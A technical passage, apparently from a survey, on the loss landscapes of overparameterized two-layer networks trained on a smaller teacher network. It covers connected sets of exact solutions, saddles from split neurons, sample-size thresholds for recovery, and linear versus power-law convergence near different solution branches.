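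Some branches also meet away from the plane. The branch with two idle neurons meets the branch with a cancelling pair where the two idle neurons have equal input weights. It also meets a branch with one idle neuron where one of its two idle neurons has input weight w̄. More generally, Luo and colleagues prove that branches that group the neurons differently can meet only where some groups have merged.

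### One surplus neuron connects the minima

For a generic activation, a student with exactly m₀ neurons reproduces the target only if its neurons match the target's, in any order. The exact solutions are therefore m₀! isolated points, or 24 for a four-neuron target. Şimşek and colleagues proved that one extra neuron is enough to connect them all.

Their construction swaps an idle neuron with an active one in three straight moves. The first move changes the idle neuron's input weights to match the active neuron's. The second transfers the active neuron's output weight to the idle neuron, keeping the sum of their output weights constant. The originally active neuron is now idle, and the third move changes its input weights to the ones the other neuron had at the start. The network's output stays the same throughout. In the running example, this is the path from one plane to the other along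 the line. Repeated swaps produce every possible order of the neurons, and the argument extends to any larger number of surplus neurons. In deeper networks, one surplus neuron in every hidden layer has the same effect.

Gradient flow never moves along such a path, because the gradient is zero everywhere on it. The path only shows that the exact solutions form one connected set. Symmetry does restrict the flow, however. If two neurons start with identical input and output weights, their gradients are identical too, so they stay identical. A student that starts with all its neurons equal can therefore never do better than a single neuron. Neurons that start out different can become identical only in the limit of infinite time.

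Şimşek and colleagues also count the branches. Let G(r, m) be the number of ways to distribute m neurons over r labelled groups without leaving any group empty:

G(r, m) = Σᵢ (−1)^(r−i) · (r choose i) · iᵐ, with i from 1 to r.

If u student neurons lie outside the target groups, there are (m choose u) ways to pick them and G(m₀, m − u) ways to distribute the others over the target neurons. Write B(u) for the number of ways to divide the u neurons into cancelling groups, so that B(0) = 1, B(1) = 1, B(2) = 2 and B(3) = 5. The number of branches is then

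T(m₀, m) = Σᵤ (m choose u) · G(m₀, m − u) · B(u), with u from 0 to m − m₀.

This formula gives three branches for the running example and ten for the three-neuron student. With one surplus neuron, the number of branches is (m₀+2)!/2, so a five-neuron student of a four-neuron target has 360. Of these, 240 are lines on which two student neurons share one target neuron, and the other 120 have an idle neuron.

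### How smaller networks create saddles and local minima

Splitting also explains many of the places where training can stall. In *Local Minima and Plateaus in Hierarchical Structures of Multilayer Perceptrons*, Fukumizu and Amari (1999) studied how a network can be represented in the parameter space of a network with one more hidden neuron. Their networks have tanh neurons with biases and an output bias, a constant added to the output. The extra neuron can then be idle, come from splitting an existing neuron, or compute a constant that the output bias offsets.

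Suppose the smaller network cannot fit the data and has reached a point where its gradient is zero but its loss is positive. We can replace one of its neurons, with output weight a and input weights w, by two neurons that both have input weights w and have output weights λa and (1−λ)a. Each copy's output-weight derivative equals the original neuron's, and its input-weight derivatives are multiples of the original's, so all of them are zero. The larger network therefore has zero gradient along the whole line traced out by λ. Adding an idle neuron instead usually gives a nonzero gradient, because the derivative with respect to its output weight depends on the residuals that remain. At an exact solution every residual is zero, so the gradient stays zero whichever idle neuron is added.

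What happens next to the line depends on whether the two copies gain anything by moving apart. Shift the input weights of the first copy by (1−λ)v and those of the second by −λv, for some direction v. The first-order changes in the output cancel, and the loss changes by

λ(1−λ) · vᵀAv, where A = a Σᵢ rᵢσ″(w·xᵢ)xᵢxᵢᵀ,

plus terms of higher order. Fukumizu and Amari proved that the symmetric matrix A decides the matter if the smaller network was at a minimum with positive curvature in all directions. If A has eigenvalues of both signs, every point of the line is a saddle, a point of zero gradient with both higher and lower losses arbitrarily close by. If all eigenvalues of A are positive, the points with 0 < λ < 1 are local minima and the rest of the line consists of saddles. If all are negative, the local minima are the points with λ below 0 or above 1.

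With a single input and no biases, A is a number, so unless it is zero, part of the line consists of local minima. Fukumizu and Amari tested such a case with sigmoid neurons, 100 training inputs and the target 2σ(x) − σ(4x) plus slight noise. The best one-neuron network had output weight 0.984 and input weight 0.475, which gave A = 1.910. They split this neuron into equal halves and found a higher loss at all of a million random points nearby, although a two-neuron student can represent the target exactly.

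In a second experiment, with two inputs and three tanh neurons, A often had eigenvalues of both signs, but for some training sets it did not. One student started near a resulting local minimum and was updated on one training example at a time. Its error barely changed for about 50,000 passes through the data, then dropped suddenly. Updates on single examples push the parameters back and forth at random along the segment of local minima until they reach its end, where the saddles begin. Gradient flow has no such noise, so a flow that converges to one of these local minima stays there.

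At an exact solution A is zero, so moving the two halves of a split neuron apart raises the loss only at fourth order.

Şimşek and colleagues extended the construction to any number of added neurons. If a network of width r < m₀ has a zero-gradient point that uses all its neurons, splitting them in every possible way produces G(r, m) flat pieces of dimension m − r in the student's parameter space, and the gradient is zero on all of them. If the original point is a saddle with a direction of negative curvature, so is every point on these pieces. For a five-neuron student and a four-neuron target, each such zero-gradient point of a three-neuron network yields 150 pieces, each point of a two-neuron network yields 30, and each point of a one-neuron network yields one. The exact solutions in this case form 360 branches.

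For larger targets, the balance at small surplus is different. With h surplus neurons and a large m₀, the pieces that come from a point in a network k neurons too narrow outnumber the exact branches by a factor of roughly

m₀ᵏ / (2ᵏ(h+1)(h+2)…(h+k)).

For a target of 30 neurons and a student of 31, the pieces from networks of width m₀ − k outnumber the exact branches by about 6.6 to 1 for k = 1 and about 30 to 1 for k = 2. At large student widths m, the exact branches outnumber all these pieces together, provided that the narrower networks do not have too many distinct points of zero gradient. If there are at most m₀−1 choose k−1 such points at width m₀ − k, as Şimşek and colleagues assume, the ratio of pieces to exact branches falls at least as fast as ((m₀−1)/m₀)ᵐ. For 30 target neurons and 300 student neurons, this factor is about 4 in 100,000.

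These counts fit the experiments only in part. The 45-neuron students learned the four-neuron target more reliably than the five-neuron ones, but at width five the exact branches already outnumber the others, unless the narrower networks each have several distinct points of zero gradient. The number of branches also does not determine how many starting points lead to each one, and gradient flow can pass close to a saddle and then leave it. Şimşek and colleagues saw signs of this when they trained softplus networks on 10,000 images of handwritten digits. In narrow networks the gradient shrank and then grew again while the loss hardly changed, and these plateaus became shorter as the width increased.

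### Sign flips in tanh networks

Because tanh is an odd function, a neuron's output stays the same when its input and output weights both change sign. Sussmann proved in 1992 that two tanh networks without redundant neurons compute the same function only if reordering and sign flips turn one into the other. A tanh student with the same number of neurons, m₀, as its target therefore has 2^(m₀)·m₀! isolated exact solutions. For a four-neuron target, this gives 384 solutions, compared with 24 from reordering alone.

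The earlier rules for surplus neurons still apply, with two additions. Neurons with opposite input weights belong to the same group, and their output weights are added with opposite signs. In a network without biases, a neuron with zero input weights outputs zero, so its output weight is free. For the two-neuron student with a one-neuron target, these additions raise the number of flat pieces from three to twelve: four lines on which the two neurons together reproduce the target neuron, four planes on which one neuron has zero output weight, and four lines on which one neuron has zero input weights.

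These pieces also form one connected set. Farrugia-Roberts (2023), in *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks*, proved for tanh networks with biases that if a network has a redundant neuron, a path of straight segments connects it to every other network of the same width that computes the same function. If half of the neurons would suffice, seven segments are enough at any width, because the spare neurons leave room to build a second copy of the function before removing the first. Networks with redundant neurons have measure zero in parameter space, but a student wider than its target can reproduce the target only with such a network.

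The sigmoid satisfies σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z), so a sign flip changes the output by a constant, which other neurons must supply. This has a curious consequence in the running example. Without an output bias, the sigmoid student (−ā, −w̄, 2ā, 0) reproduces the target, since

−āσ(−w̄·x) + 2āσ(0) = −ā + āσ(w̄·x) + ā = āσ(w̄·x).

No small change of its weights preserves this identity, so the point is an isolated exact solution, separate from the line and the planes. Şimşek and colleagues' connected set still exists for the sigmoid, but it no longer contains every exact solution. A trainable output bias would absorb the constant and remove this exception. The sign flips occur in practice. In their experiments, the active neurons of the 45-neuron sigmoid students matched the target's input weights up to sign.

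### Rescaling in ReLU networks

For ReLU, σ(cz) = cσ(z) for every positive c, so multiplying a neuron's input weights by c and dividing its output weight by c leaves the network's output unchanged. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) points out that this works only for activations with that scaling property, which sigmoid and tanh lack.

The exact solutions of a ReLU student are therefore never isolated, even without surplus neurons. Each target neuron corresponds to a curve of student neurons, (ā/c, cw̄) for c > 0, so a student of the target's width has surfaces of exact solutions of dimension m₀. These surfaces are curved because the product of the output weight ā/c and the scale c must stay constant. In the running example with ReLU in place of the exponential, the student splits the target neuron whenever its input weights are c₁w̄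 and c₂w̄, with c₁, c₂ > 0, and a₁c₁ + a₂c₂ = ā. This family and each family with an idle neuron have three dimensions. The exponential student has a line and two planes of exact solutions.

ReLU neurons can also cancel in ways that don't come from rescaling. Since max(0, z) − max(0, −z) = z, two neurons with opposite input weights and opposite output weights produce a linear function, and several such functions can add up to zero. For example, six neurons with input weights u, −u, v, −v, u + v and −(u + v) cancel if their output weights are 1, −1, 1, −1, −1 and 1, even though no two of the input weight vectors are positive multiples of each other.

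*The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks*, by Gegenfurtner and Grillo (2026), describes networks with one hidden layer as relatively well understood, unlike deeper ones. For deeper networks, *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023) proves that if every layer is at least as wide as the input, some parameter settings have no symmetries beyond reordering and rescaling neurons. In general, it is not known which other settings have this property.

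## How many samples separate exact solutions from other zero-loss solutions

Adding samples leaves the branches of exact solutions unchanged but shrinks the set of other zero-loss solutions. Each sample imposes one equation on the student's (d+1)m weights, so n samples should leave (d+1)m − n free directions. Cooper's theorem gives this count for typical labels, provided any zero-loss solutions exist.

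The proof uses the Jacobian J of the map from the weights to the student's n outputs on the samples. If J has rank n at every zero-loss solution, then by the implicit function theorem the solutions form a smooth surface with n fewer dimensions than the parameter space. By Sard's theorem, the labels for which this rank condition fails have measure zero, so labels that satisfy it lie arbitrarily close to any given ones.

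The theorem does not establish whether a zero-loss solution exists. Cooper constructs one for students with biases and at least n neurons, if the activation is zero for negative inputs and increases for positive ones. All neurons share one input weight vector, which projects the samples to different points on a line, and the biases make the neurons activate one after another along this line. The first sample activates only the first neuron, the second only the first two, and so on, so the output weights can fit the labels one at a time. According to *The critical locus of overparameterized neural networks* (2020), solutions probably exist at much smaller widths too. A solution always exists when the labels come from a target that the student can represent.

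### Why labels from a small target are special

A target with m₀ neurons has (d+1)m₀ weights, so the label vectors that such targets can produce on n inputs form a set of dimension at most (d+1)m₀. When n > (d+1)m₀, this set has measure zero in the space of all label vectors, so a theorem that holds for almost all label vectors may not hold for any in this set.

Cooper's theorem does not cover exact solutions in which the surplus neurons split target neurons. The student then has only m₀ distinct input weight vectors, so J has at most (d+1)m₀ linearly independent columns and its rank cannot reach n.

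The running example has a two-neuron student, two-dimensional inputs and a one-neuron target. With five samples and typical labels, the zero-loss solutions form a curve, if there are any. With labels generated by the target, they include a line and two planes. With a hundred samples, there are no zero-loss solutions for typical labels, but the line and planes remain for labels generated by the target.

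Luo and colleagues therefore study how the inexact zero-loss solutions, which fit the samples but not the target, are arranged around the exact ones. An exact solution is separated if a small enough ball around it contains no inexact solutions. A branch is separated if almost all of its points are.

### Separating inputs

The number of samples needed depends on the rank of J at the exact solutions. On a branch where the student has r distinct input weight vectors, l of which belong to single idle neurons, the rank at a typical point is at most r + (r−l)d. This is because each distinct vector contributes one output-weight column and, unless its neuron is idle, d input-weight columns. The other columns are multiples of these or zero.

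Badly chosen inputs can make it lower. If d = 2 and all inputs lie on one line through the origin, the two input-weight columns of each neuron are proportional, and r distinct vectors give a rank of at most 2r instead of 3r. Luo and colleagues exclude such cases with a definition. Inputs x₁, …, xₙ are separating for the distinct nonzero vectors w₁, …, wᵣ if the matrix with the rows

σ(w₁·xᵢ), …, σ(wᵣ·xᵢ), σ′(w₁·xᵢ)xᵢ, …, σ′(wᵣ·xᵢ)xᵢ

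has full rank.

For a generic activation, almost all inputs qualify. The columns of this matrix sample the functions σ(wₖ·x) and σ′(wₖ·x)x, and the power-series argument for the independence of neurons also covers these derivatives. In the coefficient of εʲ, the derivative terms carry an extra factor j, so for large j they grow too large for the other terms to cancel. Because the functions are independent, we can choose inputs one at a time so that each adds a row outside the span of the earlier rows, until there are (d+1)r rows. These rows form a square block with a nonzero determinant. The determinant is an analytic function of the inputs, and an analytic function that is not zero everywhere is zero only on a set of measure zero.

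Inputs drawn at random from a distribution with a density are therefore separating with probability one. However, the definition concerns only the rank, so two inputs that almost coincide can still be separating, even though they make one singular value of J very small.

### The thresholds

Three results follow for almost every choice of inputs.

**With at most (d+1)m₀ samples, no exact solution is separated from the other zero-loss solutions,** provided the student has at least one surplus neuron. Every exact solution contains all m₀ target weight vectors, each with a nonzero output weight on some neuron, so J has rank n. The zero-loss solutions near it therefore form a smooth surface of dimension at least (d+1)(m−m₀). Almost all of that surface consists of inexact solutions, because no branch of exact solutions has more than d(m−m₀) dimensions.

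**A branch with r distinct weight vectors is separated from inexact solutions once the number of samples n reaches r + (m+m₀−r)d.** This threshold is the branch's codimension, the number of parameters minus the branch's dimension. An inexact solution differs from the target at almost every input, so each new sample lowers the dimension of the set of inexact solutions by at least one. After n samples this dimension is at most (d+1)m − n, which is no more than the branch's dimension. Inexact solutions can touch the branch only at the edge of their own set. The edge has a lower dimension than the set, just as the ends of a curve are points, so the inexact solutions touch only a measure-zero part of the branch.

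**With more than (d+1)m samples, only exact solutions have zero loss.** After the first (d+1)m samples, any remaining inexact solutions are isolated, and one more sample removes them.

For example, take a student with 50 neurons, a three-neuron target and ten inputs, which gives 550 parameters.

| Number of samples | Exact solutions that the theorem separates |
|---|---|
| Up to 33 | None |
| 80 | Branches with 50 distinct weight vectors: three neurons copy the target and 47 are idle |
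| 296 | Branches with 26 or more distinct weight vectors |
| 503 | All branches, including those on which all surplus neurons split target neurons |
| 551 | All exact solutions, since no others are left |

Each additional distinct weight vector lowers the threshold by d − 1, which is nine samples here. Branches with many idle neurons therefore need the fewest samples. The lowest threshold, m + m₀d, rises by one sample for each added student neuron, while the highest branch threshold, m₀ + md, rises by d samples.

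For many branches, counting dimensions leaves a range of sample sizes undecided. At a typical point the rank of J is the smaller of n and r + (r−l)d. As long as n is at most r + (r−l)d and below the codimension, the zero-loss surface has more dimensions than the branch, so the branch cannot be separated. When all surplus neurons are idle, r + (r−l)d equals the codimension, and these branches become separated at exactly 80 samples in the example. When all surplus neurons split target neurons, r + (r−l)d is 33 and the codimension is 503, so the sample sizes in between remain undecided.

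Sometimes far fewer samples than the last threshold are enough. With one-dimensional input, every branch has codimension m + m₀. The difference between an exponential student and its target is a sum of at most m + m₀ exponentials. A sum of k exponentials with different real exponents has at most k − 1 zeros, so m + m₀ distinct samples exclude every inexact solution, although the student has 2m parameters.

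### Four or five samples in the running example

In the running example, the two planes with an idle neuron have codimension 4, and the line of solutions that split the target neuron has codimension 5. Four samples therefore separate the planes from other zero-loss solutions, five separate the line, and three separate neither. With four samples, the theorem is inconclusive on the line because J has rank 3 there. The following calculation shows that whether four samples separate the line depends on where the inputs lie.

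Start from a point on the line with output weights λā and (1−λ)ā, where λ is neither 0 nor 1. Shift the input weights to w̄ + (1−λ)v and w̄ − λv for a short vector v. The first-order changes cancel, and to second order the student's output changes by

½āλ(1−λ)(v·x)²·e^(w̄·x).

Small adjustments to the weights can add any small function of the form (β + b·x)e^(w̄·x), with a number β and a vector b. The student continues to fit the samples to second order if such an adjustment cancels the quadratic change at all four of them. That gives four equations for three unknowns. Any four points in the plane satisfy a relation

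q₁ + q₂ + q₃ + q₄ = 0 and q₁x₁ + q₂x₂ + q₃x₃ + q₄x₄ = 0,

with numbers qᵢ that are not all zero. If no three points lie on a line, the qᵢ are unique up to a common factor. Multiplying the four equations by the qᵢ and adding them eliminates β and b. A solution exists exactly when

Q(v) = q₁(v·x₁)² + q₂(v·x₂)² + q₃(v·x₃)² + q₄(v·x₄)² = 0.

If one input lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, it is a weighted average of them, and Q(v) is, up to sign, the weighted variance of v·x over the corners, which is positive for every nonzero v. No inexact solution lies near the chosen point, so four samples separate the line from the inexact solutions. If the four inputs form a convex quadrilateral, Q is a difference of two squares, one for each diagonal. It is zero along two directions v, and inexact solutions exist arbitrarily close to the line. For inputs drawn from a standard Gaussian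 distribution in the plane, the triangle case occurs with probability about 0.35.

The square with corners (1,0), (−1,0), (0,1) and (0,−1) gives an explicit example of the second case. Let both student neurons have output weight ā/(2 cosh t), and let their input weights be w̄ + t(1,1) and w̄ − t(1,1). The student computes

ā·e^(w̄·x)·cosh(t(x₁+x₂)) / cosh t,

where x₁ and x₂ now stand for the two coordinates of x. At every corner x₁ + x₂ is 1 or −1, so the student fits all four samples for every t. At the origin, its output is too small by a factor of cosh t, which is an error of 0.5% for t = 0.1 and 35% for t = 1. As t shrinks to zero, these students approach the point on the line where both neurons have output weight ā/2. For other shares λ, the output weights ā sinh(λt)/sinh t and ā sinh((1−λ)t)/sinh t, with input weights w̄ + (1−λ)t(1,1) and w̄ − λt(1,1), do the same. A fifth sample at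 the origin rules out every inexact member of this family.

The triangle case extends to wider students because the exponential is convex. Suppose the target has one neuron and all the student's output weights have the sign of ā. Dividing the student's output by the target's gives

Σₖ (aₖ/ā)·e^((wₖ−w̄)·x),

a convex function of x that must equal 1 at every sample. A convex function that has the same value at the corners of a triangle and at a point inside is constant on the triangle, so the student equals the target. In d dimensions, d + 2 samples are enough if one of them lies inside the simplex (the higher-dimensional triangle) formed by the others. For 50 student neurons and ten inputs, 12 such samples separate the part of the splitting branch with output weights of one sign, compared with 501 in the theorem. But random inputs in ten dimensions almost never lie this way, and the argument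 does not cover output weights of mixed sign.

### Recovery stability

Separation also determines what training does near an exact solution. Luo and colleagues call an exact solution "recovery stable" if, for some δ > 0, gradient flow from every starting point within distance δ of it converges to a student that equals the target on all inputs. The flow may converge to a different exact solution, because every exact solution computes the target.

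An exact solution is recovery stable if and only if it is separated, meaning that some ball around it contains no inexact solutions. If it is not separated, there are inexact solutions arbitrarily close to it, and a flow that starts at one of them stays there because the gradient is zero. If it is separated, the Łojasiewicz length bound keeps every flow that starts close enough inside the ball, so its end point must be exact.

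The sample thresholds therefore also apply to recovery. In the running example, no exact solution is recovery stable with three samples. Almost all points of the two planes become stable with four samples, almost all points of the line with five, and every exact solution with seven.

The theorem proves that δ exists but not how large it is. Below the last threshold, a branch can touch inexact solutions at exceptional points, and δ shrinks to zero as solutions approach those points. Training also normally starts from random weights, which may be far outside any neighbourhood the theorem covers.

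Second, the labels must be free of noise, because no exact solution fits noisy labels. With noise, Cooper's count describes the typical case, so when there are fewer samples than parameters, any zero-loss solutions generally form a smooth surface of students that also fit the noise.

### The optimistic sample size

The theorem concerns starting points near an exact solution. Other work studies the smallest number of samples that could be enough, and how close ordinary training comes to that number. *Optimistic Estimate Uncovers the Potential of Nonlinear Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) replaces the student near an exact solution with its linear approximation. This linear model needs as many samples as there are linearly independent functions among its partial derivatives. The paper defines the optimistic sample size as the smallest such number over all exact solutions.

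For a tanh student, the minimum number of samples needed for this separation is (d+1)m₀, whatever the student's width. Solutions whose surplus neurons all split target neurons attain this minimum. *Local Linear Recovery Guarantee of Deep Neural Networks at Overparameterization* (2024) also has a formal theorem about this number for two-layer tanh networks.

With surplus neurons, however, this is also the largest sample size at which Luo and colleagues' first result rules out separated solutions. The two results are compatible because the linear approximation ignores second-order terms. Suppose n = (d+1)m₀ and gradient flow starts at a small distance ε from a solution of the splitting type. It ends at a zero-loss solution roughly the same distance away. The first-order part of the remaining error has n free coefficients, which are determined by its values at n separating inputs. Since the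 total error is zero at the samples, the first-order part is only of order ε² there, and hence everywhere. The student therefore approximates the target to order ε² but generally does not equal it.

Zhang and colleagues state that their estimate does not guarantee recovery in practice, and they tested how close training comes to it. Their target was the sum of three tanh neurons,

tanh(0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂ + x₃) + tanh(0.6x₂ + 0.8x₃ + x₄) + tanh(0.6x₃ + 0.8x₄ + x₅).

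The students had biases and various widths, and the training sets had between 1 and 63 random samples. With each bias counted as an additional input weight, the formula gives 3 × 7 = 21 samples. The test error dropped to nearly zero close to this sample size over a wide range of widths. For wide students, 21 samples is far fewer than the number of parameters. The researchers tuned the training settings for each experiment, so these results show what is achievable rather than what a typical run achieves.

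The match was even closer for matrix completion, where the model is a product of two 4×4 matrices (in effect, a two-layer network without an activation function) and each sample is one entry of the target matrix. The optimistic sample size for a target of rank ρ is 8ρ − ρ², or 7, 12, 15 and 16 entries for ranks 1 to 4. With small random initial weights and 50 runs per setting, the error first vanished at these sample sizes. When the initial weights had a larger variance, recovery needed many more entries.

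### Recovering a single neuron

*Disentangle Sample Size and Initialization Effect on Perfect Generalization for Single-Neuron Target* (Zhao, Bai and Zhang, 2024) tested the separation thresholds directly. The student had one input and two tanh neurons with biases, for six parameters in total, and the target was tanh(x+1). The bias acts as a second input weight, so the thresholds are the same as in the running example.

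They first varied the scale of the random initial weights, with 100 random starts at each scale, and found that smaller scales gave lower test error. To explain what remains random when the scale approaches zero, they analysed how the neurons grow. Write γ = Σᵢ f*(xᵢ)xᵢ. Near zero weights, with their loss (half the sum of squared errors), gradient flow follows

daₖ/dt ≈ γ·wₖ,  dwₖ/dt ≈ aₖγ,

so the combination Cₖ = |γ|aₖ + γ·wₖ grows as e^(|γ|t). By the time the weights are large enough for the nonlinearity to matter, every neuron points in the same direction, and only their sizes, which are proportional to Cₖ, still depend on the start. Zhao and colleagues proved that in the limit of small initial weights, the ratio of the Cₖ determines the whole path. If the path converges to a local minimum, the ratio determines the end point too.

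For two neurons, one number therefore describes every small initialization, the smaller of |C₁/C₂| and |C₂/C₁|, which lies between 0 and 1. The researchers varied this ratio for five random sets of Gaussian inputs at each sample size, using an initial scale of 10⁻²⁰. They counted a run as a recovery if its test error fell below 10⁻⁸.

| Samples | Separated branches | Small starts that recovered the target |
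|---|---|---|
| 2 | None | None |
| 3 | None | Only those with a ratio of exactly 0 or 1 |
| 4 | Idle neuron | A range of ratios for some input sets, none for others |
| 5 | Idle neuron and split neuron | All for some input sets, not all for others |
| 6 | All exact solutions | All |

The two exceptions at three samples are students that behave like a single neuron. If the initial ratio is 1, the neurons stay equal up to sign, and if it is 0, one of them stays at zero. Three parameters remain in either case, and three samples are enough to determine them. However, a random initialization has probability zero of producing either ratio.

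The results for four and five samples show the limits of a local guarantee. With five samples, both kinds of branch are separated, but training still ended at inexact solutions for some input sets, so the neighbourhoods that lead to recovery did not contain all small starts. With six samples, Zhao and colleagues take all zero-loss solutions to be exact, whereas the theorem of Luo and colleagues requires seven. Six equations in six unknowns can have isolated extra solutions, but none of the reported runs ended at one.

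The ratio also determined which exact solution training found. In 400 runs with six samples, the student split the target neuron when |C₁/C₂| was between about 0.74 and 1.35. Otherwise, one neuron reproduced the target and the other became idle. Most runs that started with very unequal neurons therefore ended on the type of branch with an idle neuron, which needs the fewest samples to separate.

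## Smooth activations: linear convergence near some exact solutions, slower near others

Near almost every point of a separated branch, the only zero-loss solutions are those on the branch. The branch is also flat, so the Polyak-Łojasiewicz (PL) inequality holds near such a point exactly when the loss curves upward in every direction perpendicular to the branch. Luo and colleagues check this by comparing the rank of the Hessian with the branch's codimension. The two are equal on some branches, where gradient flow converges linearly. On the others the rank is smaller, and a typical flow converges more slowly.

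### Counting the slow directions

On a branch with r distinct weight vectors, l of which belong to single idle neurons, the Hessian has rank r + (r−l)d at a typical point, given enough samples, and the branch has codimension r + (m+m₀−r)d. The difference,

(m + m₀ − 2r + l)d,

is the number of slow directions. They lead away from the branch, but the loss has no curvature along them.

The formula can be understood one group of neurons at a time. All neurons in a group have the same input weights w, and shifting those of neuron k by a small vector δₖ changes the output by aₖ(δₖ·x)σ′(w·x) to first order. The group's total first-order effect therefore depends only on the sum of the aₖδₖ, which has d components. A group of s neurons has sd input weights. If the group reproduces a target neuron, d combinations of these weights change the output to first order, and the other (s−1)d are slow. If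 it is a cancelling group, shifting all its neurons together does not change the output at all, so d of those (s−1)d directions lie along the branch and only (s−2)d are slow. An idle neuron has no slow directions, because the branch contains every choice of its input weights.

A surplus neuron therefore adds d slow directions if it shares a target neuron with another student neuron, or if it joins a cancelling group that already has two members. On separated branches, the rate is linear when exactly one student neuron copies each target neuron and the rest are idle or in cancelling pairs. Splitting even one target neuron among several student neurons generally makes the rate sublinear.

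For a three-neuron student with two-dimensional inputs and a one-neuron target, the rule makes six of the ten branches fast.

| Arrangement of the three neurons | Branches | Codimension | Hessian rank | Slow directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One copies the target neuron, two are idle | 3 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| One copies it, two cancel | 3 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Two split it, one is idle | 3 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| All three split it | 1 | 7 | 3 | 4 |

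The two middle rows have the same codimension but different rates. In the running example, the planes with an idle neuron have no slow directions, while the line where the neurons split the target has two. For the student with 50 neurons, ten inputs and a three-neuron target, a branch where all surplus neurons split target neurons has 470 slow directions.

Luo and colleagues prove that flows ending at almost any point of a separated branch without slow directions converge linearly, and that the loss along them does too. On a separated branch with slow directions, the loss is not Morse-Bott at any point. PL therefore fails, and no single exponential rate covers all nearby starting points. (The theorem as printed describes the slow branches by l < 2r − m − m₀, which no branch satisfies, and asks for m − r more samples than necessary. The lemma behind it implies the opposite inequality and the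 lower threshold.)

The proof divides the coordinates near the branch into three sets: z along the branch, y in the curved directions and x in the slow ones. If there are no slow coordinates, y decays exponentially. The speed of z is of order |y|², so z moves very little before it stops, and the flow arrives perpendicular to the branch.

With slow coordinates, every point of the branch has its own centre manifold, the surface on which nearby flows settle once their fast coordinates have decayed. These surfaces vary smoothly from point to point, which leads to the bound

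|y| ≤ C|x|² + C′e^(−βt),

where β can be as close as one likes to the smallest positive Hessian eigenvalue. Unless the flow itself converges exponentially, the first term eventually dominates. The flow then arrives tangent to the directions in which the Hessian is zero, and the loss is at most of order D⁴ + e^(−βt), where D is the distance to the end point. Luo and colleagues do not convert this bound into a power of time, and they report no experiments. The following calculation supplies the power.

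### The quartic valley

Suppose two student neurons share a target neuron, with output weights a₁ and a₂ that add up to ā. Pull their input weights apart by a short vector v, as in the calculation with four samples, moving neuron 1 by (a₂/ā)v and neuron 2 by −(a₁/ā)v. For a general smooth activation, the output then changes to second order by

½(a₁a₂/ā)(v·x)²σ″(w̄·x).

The error is of order |v|², so the squared loss is of order |v|⁴.

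For the exponential activation and two-dimensional inputs, the same small adjustments as before have the form (β + b·x)e^(w̄·x) and can cancel some of this error at the samples. They can cancel all of it only if every sample satisfies (v·x)² = β + b·x, which means that all the inputs lie on one parabola or on two parallel lines. No such curve passes through five points in general position, so with five or more typical samples some error remains for every nonzero v, and the floor of the valley rises as |v|⁴.

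Let λ = a₁/ā be the first neuron's share of the target's output weight. The loss along the floor is then

λ²(1−λ)²ā²·q·|v|⁴,

where q depends on the samples and on the direction of v. Gradient flow in such a valley gives |v| ∝ t^(−1/2). The fast coordinates follow as |v|², or t⁻¹, and the loss falls as t⁻²:

L ≈ S² / (64ā²q t²), with S = (λ² + (1−λ)²) / (λ(1−λ)).

The constant is smallest for an even split, where S = 2. It is about 20 times larger at λ = 0.1, and it grows without limit as λ approaches 0 or 1, where the line meets the planes.

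For example, take ā = 1, a w̄ so short that e^(w̄·x) is practically 1 at every sample, and five inputs at the origin, (1,0), (−1,0), (0,1) and (0,−1). At the even split, the Hessian has eigenvalues 20, 2, 2, 0, 0 and 0. One of the zero directions runs along the line, and the other two are the slow directions. The constant q is 0.3 when v points along a coordinate axis and 0.05 when it points along a diagonal.

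In a quartic valley with several slow directions, the flow turns towards those in which the loss rises most slowly. Here v turns towards a diagonal, with |v|² ≈ 20/t and L ≈ 1.25/t², so the loss is about 3×10⁻⁷ at t = 2,000 and 3×10⁻¹¹ at t = 200,000. Along the diagonals, students can also fit the four corners without equalling the target. Those students do not fit the fifth sample, but the loss still rises only slowly in these directions.

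Suppose instead that a flow on the same samples ends on a plane, with one neuron idle at input weights (1,1). The smallest positive Hessian eigenvalue there is 0.08, so the loss eventually falls as e^(−0.16t), a factor of 100 every 29 units of time. The rate depends strongly on where the idle neuron stops. If its input weights are (0.1, 0.1), close to w̄, a 100-fold drop takes about 115,000 units of time. Although this convergence is linear, the power law on the line would give a lower loss for a very long time.

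The calculation also gives the limiting direction. The displacement v shrinks as t^(−1/2) and everything else as t⁻¹, so late in training almost all of the remaining distance is the gap between the two neurons' input weights. These two weight vectors approach w̄ from opposite sides if the neurons' output weights have the same sign, and from the same side if the signs differ.

Two neurons that start with identical weights avoid the slow phase because v stays zero, but a random start gives identical weights with probability zero.

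In other flows, the loss falls more slowly than t⁻². When three student neurons with output weights of mixed sign share a target neuron, they can sometimes move apart without changing the network's output to first or second order. For example, if the target neuron has output weight 3 and the student neurons have output weights 2, 2 and −1, shifting their input weights by −0.27, 1 and 1.46 times the same short vector makes the first-order and second-order changes cancel, up to rounding. The loss then grows only as the sixth power of the shift. Since the flow turns towards the directions in which the loss grows most slowly, it ends with L ∝ t^(−3/2). This cancellation cannot happen if all the output weights have the target's sign.

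### Which branches training finds

Training often ends on slow branches. Şimşek and colleagues trained 50 ten-neuron students on a four-neuron target, and only 88 neurons across all 50 students were idle or in cancelling pairs. On a fast branch, all six of a student's surplus neurons must be idle or in cancelling pairs, so at most 14 students ended on one. At least 36 ended where, according to the rule, gradient flow converges sublinearly.

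The convergence rate also depends on the initial weights. In Zhao and colleagues' work, two tanh neurons split the target neuron only when they started with similar strengths, so the loss should eventually decay as t⁻² in that case and exponentially when the neurons start out very unequal.

### Few samples: fast convergence to another function

The slow directions also disappear when there are at most (d+1)m₀ samples. The zero-loss solutions around every exact solution then form a smooth surface on which J has rank n, so PL holds. Every flow that starts close enough to an exact solution therefore converges linearly, even if that solution splits target neurons. But with surplus neurons, the flow almost always ends at one of the inexact solutions that make up most of the surface.

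In the running example with three samples, the adjustment (β + b·x)e^(w̄·x) has three free coefficients and can cancel the second-order error at all three inputs, so the valley floor is completely flat. The two neurons stop moving as soon as the student fits the samples, with their input weights still different. With more samples, the loss is zero only when the input weights are equal, and gradient flow takes a long time to close the gap between them.

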